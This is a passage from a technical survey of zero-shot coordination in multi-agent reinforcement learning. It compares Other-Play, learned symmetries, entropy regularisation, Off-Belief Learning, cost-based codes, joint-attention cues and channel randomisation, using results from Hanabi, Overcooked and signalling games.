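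Averaging can also help agents whose training involved no relabelling. Averaging over ten shuffles raised the cross-play score of agents trained by ordinary Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, from 10.53 to 13.62. The score of Other-Play agents rose from 15.32 to 16.48, which suggests that training on all 120 shuffles had not fully taught them to treat the colours alike. But the score of SAD agents rose only from 2.52 to 3.61. Muglich and colleagues warn that if a network behaves very differently under each relabelling, the average will be close to random play.

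One Q-learning agent took a hint about the fourth colour as an instruction to discard its first card. After averaging, it responded more consistently to hints about different colours. On a free channel, averaging removes the code altogether. A sender that used A for the cup and B for the key will then send each message half the time, whichever object it means.

### Relabellings that preserve only the score

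Suppose two players each press one of two buttons. They get a point immediately if both press the first, a point one step later if both press the second, and nothing if they press different buttons. Swapping the buttons changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the task, and Other-Play would not shuffle the buttons. But both conventions earn one point, so separate self-play runs can settle on different buttons.

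Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, defined a wider class of relabellings that includes this swap. An ordinary symmetry has to leave every step of the task unchanged. An expected return symmetry only has to turn each of the best self-play policies into another of the best:

$$\Phi^{ER}=\{\phi:\ \phi(\pi)\in\Pi^{*}\ \text{for every}\ \pi\in\Pi^{*}\}.$$

Here $\Pi^{*}$ contains the highest-scoring policies among those that sometimes try every action and favour better actions. Without this condition, a relabelling could scramble an agent's behaviour in situations that its own team never reaches but that a stranger might lead it into.

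The program learns these relabellings from self-play teams, so it needs no list of symmetries. In the Hanabi experiment, each developer trained six teams and froze them. The program then picked two moves to swap and trained a small network to rewrite the agents' observations to match. The training rewarded rewritings that let the frozen teams still score well. It also favoured relabellings that undo themselves when applied twice and still work when combined with others. After trying 64 random swaps, each developer kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and ran Other-Play with them.

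In Hanabi, self-play agents averaged 4.02 points with strangers, Other-Play agents using all 120 colour shuffles averaged 8.61, and agents using the 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64. The agents using learned relabellings still scored 23.74 with their own partners. These scores can be compared only with each other, because the earlier Other-Play score of 15.32 came from a different learning algorithm. One likely reason the learned relabellings did better than the colour shuffles is that they can swap a colour hint with a rank hint, which no colour shuffle does.

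The result is less impressive in Overcooked V2, a version of the kitchen game in which the cooks have different information. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but agents' scores with their own partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank mainly because of that fall.

The wider class doesn't make a free channel usable either, because it includes every ordinary symmetry and therefore every swap of interchangeable messages. Using it can also discard a distinction that strangers could have used. In the button game, two developers might both prefer the earlier point, but shuffling the buttons gives either convention a score of 1/2. The class also misses some habits. In the game with two levers and two rounds, no fixed relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch", and Muglich and colleagues report that their method fails there.

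### More randomness during training

Many learning programs already include a bonus for randomness, which keeps agents trying different actions. They measure randomness by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always picks the same action and 0.69 for an even choice between two. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that raising this coefficient can stop agents from making arbitrary choices.

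To see why, suppose two agents earn 1 for pulling the same one of two levers, and one of them happens to pull the left lever 60 per cent of the time. Pulling left then earns its partner 0.6 on average, and pulling right earns 0.4. The best balance between this difference and the bonus is to pull left with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.25, this probability is 0.69. Each agent strengthens the other's preference until both pull left about 98 per cent of the time. A run that started with a preference for the right lever would settle on it just as firmly. With $\alpha$ at 1, the probability is 0.55, so the preference shrinks and both agents end up choosing each lever half the time, wherever they started. The threshold between the two outcomes is $\alpha = 0.5$.

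Choosing evenly between two levers is no use, but the same pressure can lead agents to an option that works with any partner. Forkel and colleagues describe a game with three options. Two agents earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses each. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. With a partner that chooses at random, the first option earns 1/3 on average and the third earns 1. Once $\alpha$ passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every training run favoured the third option. After training, the developer removes the leftover randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action. Agents trained separately in this way then earn 1 when paired, whereas agents from separate self-play runs average 0.

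Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry without anyone having to list them. The proof assumes that the program stores a separate number for every action after every possible history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the theorem also covered finite steps with noisy estimates, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture. The theorem doesn't apply to a common variant of the bonus, one that rewards agents for reaching situations where their later choices will be random.

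Real programs use neural networks and noisy estimates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about them. The measured effect in Hanabi was still very large. With 0.01 as the low coefficient and 0.05 as the high one (0.08 for five players), the average scores were:

| Players | Low: own partners | Low: strangers | High: own partners | High: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
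| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Each average comes from only four or five training runs. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with different coefficients were also almost fully compatible if both coefficients were high and close together, so two developers may not need to agree on an exact value. Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients. In Yokai, the gap between partners and strangers closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn the game.

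A small game shows how too much randomness can prevent cooperation. A sender sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. It can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show the receiver the pet, or end the game for 1 point. The receiver earns 10 for naming the pet correctly, loses 10 for naming it wrongly, and gets 1 for declining to answer. Self-play agents invent a code with the light, which earns 10 with their own partners but averages 0 with partners from other runs. The best policy without such a code is to show the pet, which earns 7 in total. In tests, coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 led to this policy.

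If the penalty for showing the pet is 8, showing it would still earn a net 2 with a reliable receiver, but training with a high coefficient doesn't find this policy. With $\alpha$ at 8, a receiver that sees the pet names it correctly 71 per cent of the time, declines 23 per cent and is wrong 6 per cent. Showing the pet therefore earns about 6.8 before the penalty. This is more than a penalty of 3 but less than a penalty of 8, so when the penalty is 8 the sender learns to end the game.

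The light stays unused in both versions, because a policy that respects the symmetry can't prefer one light code over the other. On a free channel with no such alternatives, taking the most likely action after training could even bring arbitrary codes back. The sender should learn to send A and B equally often, but real training leaves small accidental differences, and always choosing the likelier message would turn such a difference into a fixed code.

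### Reading past moves as if they were random

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues prevented private conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent assumes that a fixed reference policy, $\pi_0$, chose all of them. It then learns a policy, $\pi_1$, that does best if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done, and $\tau$ is a full history of the game that would fit it, the agent's belief is

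$$B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)=P(\tau\mid\tau^i,\pi_0).$$

The reference policy usually picks its moves at random. Developers have to agree on it and need a simulator of the task, but they don't need to know the symmetries. In a task where agents take turns, each reference policy leads to exactly one $\pi_1$, provided that an action's probability depends smoothly on its value, so that equally good actions are equally likely. Developers can compute $\pi_1$ backwards from the last turn, because the reference policy fixes the belief at each turn.

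For Hanabi, the program first trains a belief model on games played by the reference policy to predict a player's hidden cards. During main training, it samples a possible hand from this model before each move. It then tries the move in a simulated game with that hand, has the partner reply using the current version of $\pi_1$, and learns from the resulting reward.

Suppose no card is on the table yet, and my partner tells me that one of my cards is green. I can see no other green cards. The deck has ten green cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Only a green 1 is playable. If my partner chooses hints at random, the hint doesn't depend on the card's rank, so the chance that I can play it is 3/10. If we had trained together, we might have a convention of hinting colours only for playable cards, and I would play it at once. But doing that with a partner who hints at random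 would lose a life 70 per cent of the time.

A first-level agent waits, but it can still cooperate. It has a reason to share facts because it expects its partner to use them well. In this position, the better hint would be that the card is a 1, because every 1 is playable before any card has been played. In Hu and colleagues' tests, first-level agents knew both the colour and the rank of over 60 per cent of the cards they played.

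A free message gives the receiver no such fact. If the intent is either the cup or the key, a random sender picks A with probability 1/2 in both cases, so

$$P(\text{cup}\mid A)=\frac{\tfrac12 P(\text{cup})}{\tfrac12 P(\text{cup})+\tfrac12 P(\text{key})}=P(\text{cup}).$$

The message leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged, so the sender gains nothing by choosing A over B and sends them equally often. A green hint in Hanabi does change the receiver's beliefs, because the rules don't allow even a random player to call a red card green.

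In the pet game, when showing the pet took 5 off the score, first-level agents ignored the light and showed the pet. They scored 5 with both their partners and strangers. An agent trained to do well with a random partner would end the game instead, because such a partner wouldn't use what it saw. Off-Belief Learning avoids this by treating only past actions as random.

### Adding levels of interpretation

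Developers can repeat the method with $\pi_1$ as the new reference policy. Suppose a first-level partner would give the green hint with probability 0.4 if the card were a 1 and 0.1 otherwise. These numbers are invented, but they show the calculation. A second-level agent would put the chance that the card is playable at

$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.1}=0.63,$$

up from 0.3. The hint now means more than its literal content, and two developers who start from the same reference policy should arrive at the same extra meaning.

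In theory, free messages stay meaningless at every level, because first-level senders already use them equally for all intents. In practice, small training errors can build up. Hu and colleagues found that their runs in the game with the pet began to diverge at higher levels, and they attribute this to noise in situations that rarely occur. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Off-Belief Learning with exactly computed beliefs to remove one source of such errors.

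The Hanabi results improved with each level. Hu and colleagues also paired the agents with their rank-hint and colour-hint Other-Play agents:

| Level | Own partners | Strangers, same method | Rank-hint agent | Colour-hint agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

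From the second level on, the agents got better with the partner that used colour hints and slightly worse with the one that used rank hints. Agents at the higher levels seem to have adopted their own colour-based convention. It forms the same way in each run, so it works between separately trained agents that used the same method, but it can still mislead other partners.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how far these agents go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the hints and visible cards alone, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. First-level agents failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, and fifth-level agents 21.68 points less often. People on an online Hanabi site, whose community teaches a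 system of conventions, failed 26.16 points less often. Agents at all five levels failed to learn to make much use of hints that point to a card other than the one they name, where people had their largest advantage.

Forkel and colleagues trained their own Off-Belief Learning agents to the sixth level in two-player Hanabi. With partners they had not trained with, those agents averaged 24.30, slightly below the 24.45 averaged by agents trained with the higher entropy coefficient. Each Off-Belief Learning run also took more than 240 hours of computing, compared with a little over 40 for a high-entropy run. But high entropy gives developers no control over how much agents read into each other's actions. It is less clear whether either method works when separate developers write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues tested this only for Other-Play and describe Off-Belief Learning as an open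 question.

### Learning from earlier rounds

None of these methods can make a free message understandable at a first meeting, because the limit Treutlein and colleagues proved applies to all of them. They improve communication only where a signal already conveys a fact, such as a Hanabi hint or the sight of the pet. Elsewhere, they stop agents from acting on codes that their partners don't share.

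The methods differ more when agents that have not trained together play several rounds. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of three levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 point whenever they match. Other-Play agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat their choice, and if they don't, both switch to the lever that neither pulled. They average 4/3 points out of a possible 2. Equivariant networks allow the same strategy because it treats all three levers alike. The learned relabellings also allow it, since in this game they were exactly the six ways of shuffling the levers.

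Off-Belief Learning agents treat their partner's first choice as meaningless, so they choose at random in both rounds and average only 2/3. If both players always choose at random, no lever is better than another in either round, so neither player gains by changing its policy. By the theorem about high entropy, this random policy is the only one that training can reach above the threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the ten-round game on a free channel, where agents can reach 95 per cent accuracy by learning from earlier rounds. Agents that treat every past message as random, or that train above the entropy threshold, would stay at 50 per cent.

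## Fixing meanings by shared features of the world

Separately trained agents cannot agree on what messages mean if sending them takes no effort, because nothing distinguishes one message from another. But real messages often differ. A robot that signals by moving spends more energy on a wide swing of its arm than on a small turn, and it has to signal some things more often than others. Two developers who have never met can both measure these facts. If each trains agents to save energy, both should end up with the lowest-energy message for the most common intent.

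### Cheap messages for common intents

Suppose there are five intents, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. This pattern is a Zipf distribution, which roughly describes how often words occur in human languages. The frequencies are about 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09.

If five messages cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of energy, a team can match them to the intents in order. An intent that is k times rarer than the first then costs k times as much to send, so every intent contributes the same amount to the average cost:

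$$5\times\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15}\approx 2.19.$$

The reversed code, which assigns the lowest-energy message to the rarest intent, uses 3.81 units of energy. A code picked at random uses 3 on average. All 120 one-to-one codes convey the intents equally well, so energy is the only reason to prefer one over another.

To see why only one code is best, take two intents with frequencies $p>q$ and two messages with costs $c<d$. Giving the cheaper message to the commoner intent saves

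$$(pd+qc)-(pc+qd)=(p-q)(d-c),$$

which is always positive. Any code that is out of order can therefore be improved by a swap. But if the two intents are equally common, or the two messages cost the same, the saving is zero and the codes tie again. Strangers need both differences.

### One best code, several stable ones

The ideal code can save very little compared with another code. Swapping the messages for the two most common intents adds 0.22 to the average cost, but swapping those for the two rarest adds only 0.02, or 1 per cent of the total. A training run could easily end with the two rarest swapped. If its sender is then paired with a receiver that uses the ideal code, the receiver will misread both rare intents, which make up a fifth of all messages.

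A bad code can also be stable. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, studied populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. In one example, one event occurs 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. One signal is free, the other costs 0.1, and being understood earns 1. A code that uses the free signal for the more common event earns 0.975 on average, and the reverse code earns 0.925. Both are stable because a player who switched alone would be misunderstood.

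The players can also get stuck without a code. If the sender always uses the free signal and the receiver always names the common event, they earn 0.75. The receiver never gets the costly signal, so it never learns a useful interpretation of it. As long as the receiver would take that signal for the common event more than 90 per cent of the time, a sender that tries it earns less. Jäger proves that a sizeable set of starting points leads to such dead ends, although random drift can eventually move a population out of them.

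Trained agents have the same trouble. In 2020, Bullard and colleagues ran their game of ten messages and five unequally frequent intents with a different penalty for each message. Strangers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.58, but partners scored 0.97. In a similar experiment in 2021, self-play agents scored 0.88 with their partners and 0.42 with strangers. When Bullard and colleagues kept only the best tenth of the runs, the agents scored 0.96 with both. The other runs had missed the best code, so a developer can remedy the problem in this game by discarding such runs before the agents meet strangers.

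People often find the code that needs the fewest signals without being told to look for it. In *Economic Laboratory Experiment on Horn's rule* (De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2008), 114 participants played in pairs, with 20 rounds per game. A computer picked a common state three quarters of the time and a rare one otherwise. The sender saw the state and could send a single meaningless signal or stay silent. When signaling carried a points penalty, a large majority saved the signal for the rare state. Without the penalty, this was still the usual code, but it was less dominant and depended more on what the participants had played earlier. Participants who had mostly used the opposite code without the penalty tended to switch once it was introduced.

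The experiment shows that separate pairs mostly arrive at the same code when one code takes less effort to use. It doesn't show what happens at a first meeting, because these pairs had time to learn from each other.

### Learning which messages are interchangeable

Costs help less when several messages have the same cost. Bullard and colleagues' harder task had 17 messages for the five intents. One message had the lowest cost, and the other 16 fell into four groups of four, with equal costs within each group.

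Suppose the cost levels are 1 to 5. The most common intent occurs 44% of the time. The lowest-cost self-play code gives it the single message at level 1 and gives the other four intents the four messages at level 2, for an average cost of 1.56. Those four messages can be assigned in 24 ways, so two separately trained agents will agree on the most common intent and, on average, on a quarter of the rest. They should score about 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58. The best self-play runs scored 0.57 with separately trained partners.

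Other-Play would prevent this by shuffling the messages within each group, but only if the program already knew the groups. Bullard and colleagues observed that developers don't need every symmetry of a task, only those that make good policies incompatible, and that a program can find these by comparing the policies themselves. Their algorithm, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, repeats four steps:

1. Train a set of teams with Other-Play, using the relabellings found so far. At first there are none, so this is ordinary self-play.
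2. Take each pair of good teams, with policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, and search for a relabelling $\phi$ that makes the second behave like the first. The search reduces

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(a\mid\tau)\,\|\,\pi_j(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau))\big),$$

where $\tau$ is what an agent has observed and done, $a$ is its next action, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

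3. Add the relabelling to the list if $L(\phi)$ is close enough to zero.
4. Stop if the teams score about as well with strangers as with their own partners. Otherwise, return to step 1.

One round may not be enough in the task with 17 messages. After the first round, the program finds that the four messages at level 2 are interchangeable. Once it shuffles them, they can carry only one intent, so the three rarest intents move to level 3, where separate runs again assign them differently. The next round leaves two intents at level 4. If every run finds the lowest-cost code available, each intent has its own cost level by the fourth round. The sender may then use any message at the right level, and the receiver needs to recognise only the level. A receiver from another run can understand this code, though its average cost is 2.19 instead of 1.56.

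Average scores over ten pairs of agents were:

| Training | Ten different costs: partners | Ten different costs: strangers | Tied costs: partners | Tied costs: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play, symmetries supplied | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

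Always naming the most common intent would score 0.44. When costs were tied, the new method did as well as Other-Play did when given the correct symmetries, and both scored only 0.02 lower with their own partners than ordinary self-play did.

Bullard and colleagues then removed the costs, the uneven frequencies, or both. The new method's scores with strangers were:

| | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
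|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The 0.27 is lower than 0.44 because the agents' reward in training depended on the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the right intent. Under that rule, the receiver's best response to a meaningless message is to name each intent as often as it occurs. The probability that it is right is then the sum of the squared frequencies, which is 0.28.

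The method depends on good training runs. Bullard and colleagues warn that suboptimal policies can lead the program to learn a false equivalence. Suppose one team has the ideal code and another has swapped the messages for the two rarest intents. Exchanging the messages at levels 4 and 5 turns one policy into the other, and the search compares only the policies' behavior, ignoring message costs. Later teams would then train as if the two levels were interchangeable, and their receivers couldn't tell the two rarest intents apart. Even if they got everything else right, they could score at most 0.91. The stopping rule wouldn't catch the mistake, because these teams would do equally badly with partners and strangers.

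The experiment was also about as simple as such a test can be. Each agent was a single-layer neural network, each round had one message, and the program could calculate the exact direction in which to adjust the networks. Bullard and colleagues leave larger and continuous tasks to later work.

### Signalling with a moving arm

Their earlier experiment shows how much harder a continuous task can be. In 2020, Bullard and colleagues trained ten agents to signal by moving a simulated robot arm with four joints. The sender expressed an intent, such as "yes", "turn left" or "come here", in a five-step movement. The receiver watched the joints and named the intent. Random noise disturbed each movement, so different intents needed clearly distinct movements. Training penalised wrong answers and the effort of speeding up or slowing down the joints.

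The agents learned to understand their own partners almost perfectly but didn't understand strangers. The researchers therefore added an observer that learned by watching eight of the agents, and tested it on the other two. This is easier than a first meeting between two separately trained agents, because the observer had already seen how eight similar agents signal. In one version, the observer received the full movement. In another, it received a single number, the energy the movement had used. Without any special preparation of the senders, its scores were:

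| Intents | Always naming the commonest | Observer given the movement | Observer given the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The senders had evidently learned to use different amounts of energy for different intents, in an order that was partly the same across agents. But the observer failed to find that pattern in the full movements, even though the energy can be calculated from them. It did well only when the researchers gave it a hint about what to look at, and two developers would have to agree on such a hint. Training the senders to make low-energy movements before they learned to communicate helped in one case, with ten intents, where the observer that saw full movements scored 0.56.

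Even with the energy supplied, scores fell as the number of intents grew. The most common intent nearly always had the lowest energy, but the rare ones kept swapping places in the energy order during training, and some runs ended with them in the wrong order. To correct the order, a sender has to move the energy of one intent past that of another. While the two overlap, a receiver that relies on energy confuses them, so the score drops before it improves. The final gain is tiny when the intents are almost equally rare.

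### Measuring the same costs and frequencies

All these experiments gave every agent exactly the same energy requirements and frequencies. Real developers would have to measure them, and their numbers could differ as long as the order was the same and every message was worth the energy it took. A robot with a heavy arm and efficient wheels may use less energy to turn than to wave, while another robot uses less to wave. Each would then learn a sensible code that the other misreads.

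Developers can also misjudge the order of intents when they measure frequencies from limited data. Suppose each developer estimates the five Zipf frequencies from 100 records of its own users. The two rarest intents would appear about 11 and 9 times on average, and chance would reverse their order roughly three times in ten. Two developers would disagree on that order about 43 per cent of the time. With 1,000 records each, they would still disagree about 11 per cent of the time. With ten intents, the two rarest differ in frequency by only 0.004, so developers would need far more data.

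This kind of code also takes more effort to use as the vocabulary grows. If each new message takes one more unit of effort than the last, the matched code averages 3.4 units per message for ten Zipf-distributed intents and 19 for a hundred.

Developers could avoid physical measurement by assigning an artificial penalty to each message, but they would have to agree on the penalties, which would be design choices. Bullard and colleagues prefer energy use as the penalty because the environment imposes it on everyone.

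### Following a partner's attention

Costs and frequencies don't help when the options are alike. Suppose two agents must choose the same one of five cards, but the cards are shuffled and recoloured separately for each agent, so neither can rely on colour or position. Two people could solve this by watching each other's eyes until both were looking at the same card. Psychologists call this shared focus joint attention.

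*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar cue. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which records how much weight the network gives to each part of the image. At every step, the program translates this map into the partner's shuffled view and passes it to the partner. If one agent attends to a particular card, the partner's copy highlights the same card, whatever its colour or position in the partner's view.

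Training combines Other-Play with an extra term that draws each agent's attention towards objects its partner is about to attend to:

$$-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{e}q_t^{j}(e)\log p_t^{i}(e).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p_t^i(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$, and $q_t^j(e)$ is larger the sooner its partner $j$ will focus on that object. An object detector locates the relevant objects during training.

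In the card game, agents had seven steps to look at the cards before making a private choice. Over 48 seeds, they matched 87.2 per cent of the time with their own partners and 82.3 per cent with strangers. Agents trained by self-play, Other-Play or high entropy matched strangers only at chance, about one time in five. Those agents received no information about what their partner was doing, so the comparison is not very informative. Tests that removed one part of the method are more useful. Without Other-Play, agents matched their own partners perfectly but strangers only at chance. Without the extra training term, agents still received each other's maps but matched no better than chance.

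The agents have room to improve. Suppose each starts on a random card and, whenever the two differ, either stays or moves to its partner's card with equal probability. They match as soon as exactly one of them moves, which happens half the time. With seven chances, they would match more than 99 per cent of the time.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested the method in two larger games, with 12 seeds each. In a food-collecting game with eight apples, two agents had to reach the same apple and pick it up together. Self-play agents scored 0.356 with their partners and 0.229 with strangers. Agents with the attention cue scored 0.460 with their partners and 0.446 with strangers.

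The advantage was less clear in Overcooked V2, where one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it. Agents with the cue scored 132.2 with strangers, compared with 125.3 for high entropy and 116.8 for Other-Play, but the high-entropy average had a standard error of 14.4. The cooks could both see part of the same area in only 262 of 400 steps, so the cue was often missing. Centring each image on the agent may have mattered more than the cue. Earlier researchers reported a score of 47 for Other-Play in this kitchen, and Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher score to this change, which stopped agents from forming conventions about fixed positions.

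The attention cue is harder to share than energy costs. Anyone in a room can see where a person is looking, but a network's attention map stays inside the program unless a developer sends it out. Two companies would have to agree to exchange these maps in a common format, with a common way of locating objects. The agents in the experiments had the same network design and differed only in their seeds, so their maps already had the same format. Benintendi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people can use the cue.

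## Learning or translating a stranger's code

No training method can make a free message understandable to strangers who share no labels and exchange only that message. But an agent can learn an arbitrary code from evidence of how its partner uses it. That evidence can come from a short lesson at the start of the meeting, the results of the first few rounds, or recordings of the partner's earlier messages.

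### A lesson before the real message

Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, designed a game in which one agent teaches its code to another. The game has three objects, which were binary numbers in the experiment. In the first three steps, both agents see the same object at each step, with each object appearing once in any order, and the teacher sends one of five symbols each time. In the fourth step, only the teacher sees one of the objects. The teacher sends a symbol, and the pair scores if the student names the object correctly.

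Suppose the teacher sends D when both agents see the lamp, A for the cup and E for the key. Later, when only the teacher can see the cup, it sends A. The student can work out the meaning by remembering which object was in view when A last arrived, even if it had never met this teacher before.

Ordinary training doesn't produce students that learn a stranger's code from demonstrations. Partners that train together can store one fixed code in their networks, which lets the student ignore the three demonstrations. Cope and Schoots trained six agents this way. All six scored perfectly with their own partners, but over 30 pairings of strangers they averaged 0.39, close to the 0.33 they would get by guessing.

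### Shuffling and changing the symbols

The researchers tried two ways of making a fixed code fail during training. In channel permutation, the program picks a random shuffle of the five symbols at the start of each episode and applies it to everything the teacher sends during that episode. If the shuffle turns A into D and the teacher sends A for the cup, the student receives D when both agents see the cup and D again when only the teacher sees it.

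This is the random relabelling of Other-Play, applied only to messages. Write $\sigma(g)$ for the teacher's symbol for object $g$ and $\phi$ for the shuffle. A student with a fixed code does no better than guessing under this shuffling, but one that uses the demonstrations can look for the step $t$ at which the symbol for the object $o_t$ was the same as the final one:

$$\phi(\sigma(o_t))=\phi(\sigma(g)).$$

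If the teacher uses a different symbol for each object, this is true only when $o_t=g$, because a shuffle never merges two symbols. The student is then right under all 120 shuffles. In the referential game with a single message, Other-Play gave agents no reason to use the channel. Here the same shuffling leads them to a code that works with strangers, because they have three steps to learn the labels before they need them.

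Shuffling only some of the symbols is less effective. When Cope and Schoots shuffled two of the five, strangers' scores improved somewhat but varied widely. With this shuffle, a student using a fixed code would still be right in at least 80 per cent of training episodes, because half the shuffles change nothing and the others affect any given symbol two times in five.

The other method, message mutation, has a set probability of replacing each symbol the teacher sends during the lesson with a random one that has not yet appeared in the episode. If the teacher sends A for the cup but the student receives D, the teacher then has to send D when it sees the cup alone.

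Mutation also requires a different training score, because an agent judged only on the final answer can keep ignoring the lesson. Cope and Schoots penalised the student for an answer that didn't follow from the demonstrations, and the teacher for using one symbol for several objects or giving a final symbol that didn't match the demonstrations. Without mutation, agents trained with these penalties still settled on fixed codes.

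The results with strangers, measured with an undisturbed channel, were:

| Training | Accuracy with strangers | Student responsiveness | Teacher responsiveness | Diversity of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All five symbols shuffled | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 per cent mutation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 per cent mutation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

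The difference between 0.96 and 0.98 means little. The mutation result comes from only six pairings of strangers and the permutation result from 30.

### Who adapts to whom

A high score between partners can't show whether the student learned from the lesson, because a teacher with a fixed code demonstrates the same code every time. Cope and Schoots therefore replaced the teacher with a simple program that invents a new one-to-one code in each episode. If $L$ is the student's average cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability it gives to the answer that the lesson implies, its responsiveness is

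$$e^{-L}.$$

This is roughly the probability that the student typically assigns to the right answer. An undecided student would score 0.33. The agents trained without randomisation scored 0 because they confidently followed their own code and ignored the one they were shown.

To test an agent as a teacher, the researchers let the program give the lesson and had the agent send only the final symbol. Agents trained with permutation scored 0 on this test. They had learned to read any code as students but used a single fixed code as teachers, which was all the game required. Such an agent couldn't take over a lesson another teacher had begun or answer a partner in the partner's own code. Agents trained with 30 per cent mutation could mostly do both.

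The last column of the table gives one divided by the largest number of objects that share a symbol. It is 1 if every object has its own symbol and 0.33 if all three have the same one. With 100 per cent mutation, the program replaced every symbol in the lesson with an unused one, so the teacher never had to produce distinct symbols itself. Without the program's help in the test, the teacher sent nearly the same symbol for every object, so even a perfectly responsive student could learn little from it.

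Both methods have practical drawbacks. Permutation took longer to train and needed more tuning before it worked reliably. Mutation needs a designer to mark which part of an episode is the lesson, and Cope and Schoots warn that the best mutation rate may differ in other tasks. Both methods also require a student that was trained to learn from lessons, because one trained by ordinary self-play would keep misreading the teacher's messages, however clear they were.

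### Codes that named time steps

When Cope and Schoots used the three penalties without any mutation, some teachers sent the same sequence of symbols in every episode, whatever objects appeared. Each symbol stood for a time step, and the student had to remember what it had seen at that step. If D always came first, it would mean the lamp in an episode where the lamp appeared first, but could mean the key in the next.

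Agents developed a code for either objects or time steps, depending on whether the network's first layer replaced negative values with zero. Two programmers could easily make different choices about this detail without thinking that it affects communication. No fixed dictionary from symbols to objects can translate a time-step code, because the meaning of the symbol D changes with every episode. But a student that has learned to use the lesson can read both kinds of code, because the final symbol always matches one that it has already received with the object in view. With randomisation, agents of both designs settled on codes for objects.

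### How long the lesson has to be

Three objects and five symbols allow 60 one-to-one codes, so a student needs $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9, bits of information to identify an unknown teacher's code. The first demonstration supplies $\log_2 5$, or 2.3, bits because the teacher could have used any of the five symbols. The second supplies 2 bits because four symbols remain, and the third supplies 1.6 because three remain.

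A student that only has to understand the teacher could skip the third demonstration. Once it knows the symbols for the cup and the key, any other symbol must mean the lamp. It would need that demonstration only if it also had to send messages in the code.

Larger vocabularies take more demonstrations to teach. A code for ten objects with ten symbols contains 21.8 bits of information and takes nine demonstrations, and one for a hundred objects with a hundred symbols contains 525 bits and takes 99. Codes built from parts would be easier to teach. If one symbol gave an object's colour and another its shape, nine well-chosen objects could be enough to teach all hundred combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, provided the student knew the code worked this way.

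Cope and Schoots used only three objects, and their agents did nothing but exchange symbols. The agents had time set aside for the lesson and saw the same object at each step. Two robots in a warehouse would have to work out when they were both looking at the same shelf, and whether a message was meant to teach the code or to report something.

### Practising with a population

Researchers had earlier hoped that agents would learn less private codes if each trained with many partners. This does lead the members of one population to converge on a shared code. *Successful Misunderstandings*, which found that pairs can succeed while using signals in opposite ways, also tested groups of three. After 100 episodes, 44 per cent of signals still succeeded in this mistaken way or failed to convey the sender's intent, but this fell to 6 per cent after 5,000 episodes. When a fourth agent joined, the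 group settled on a shared code again.

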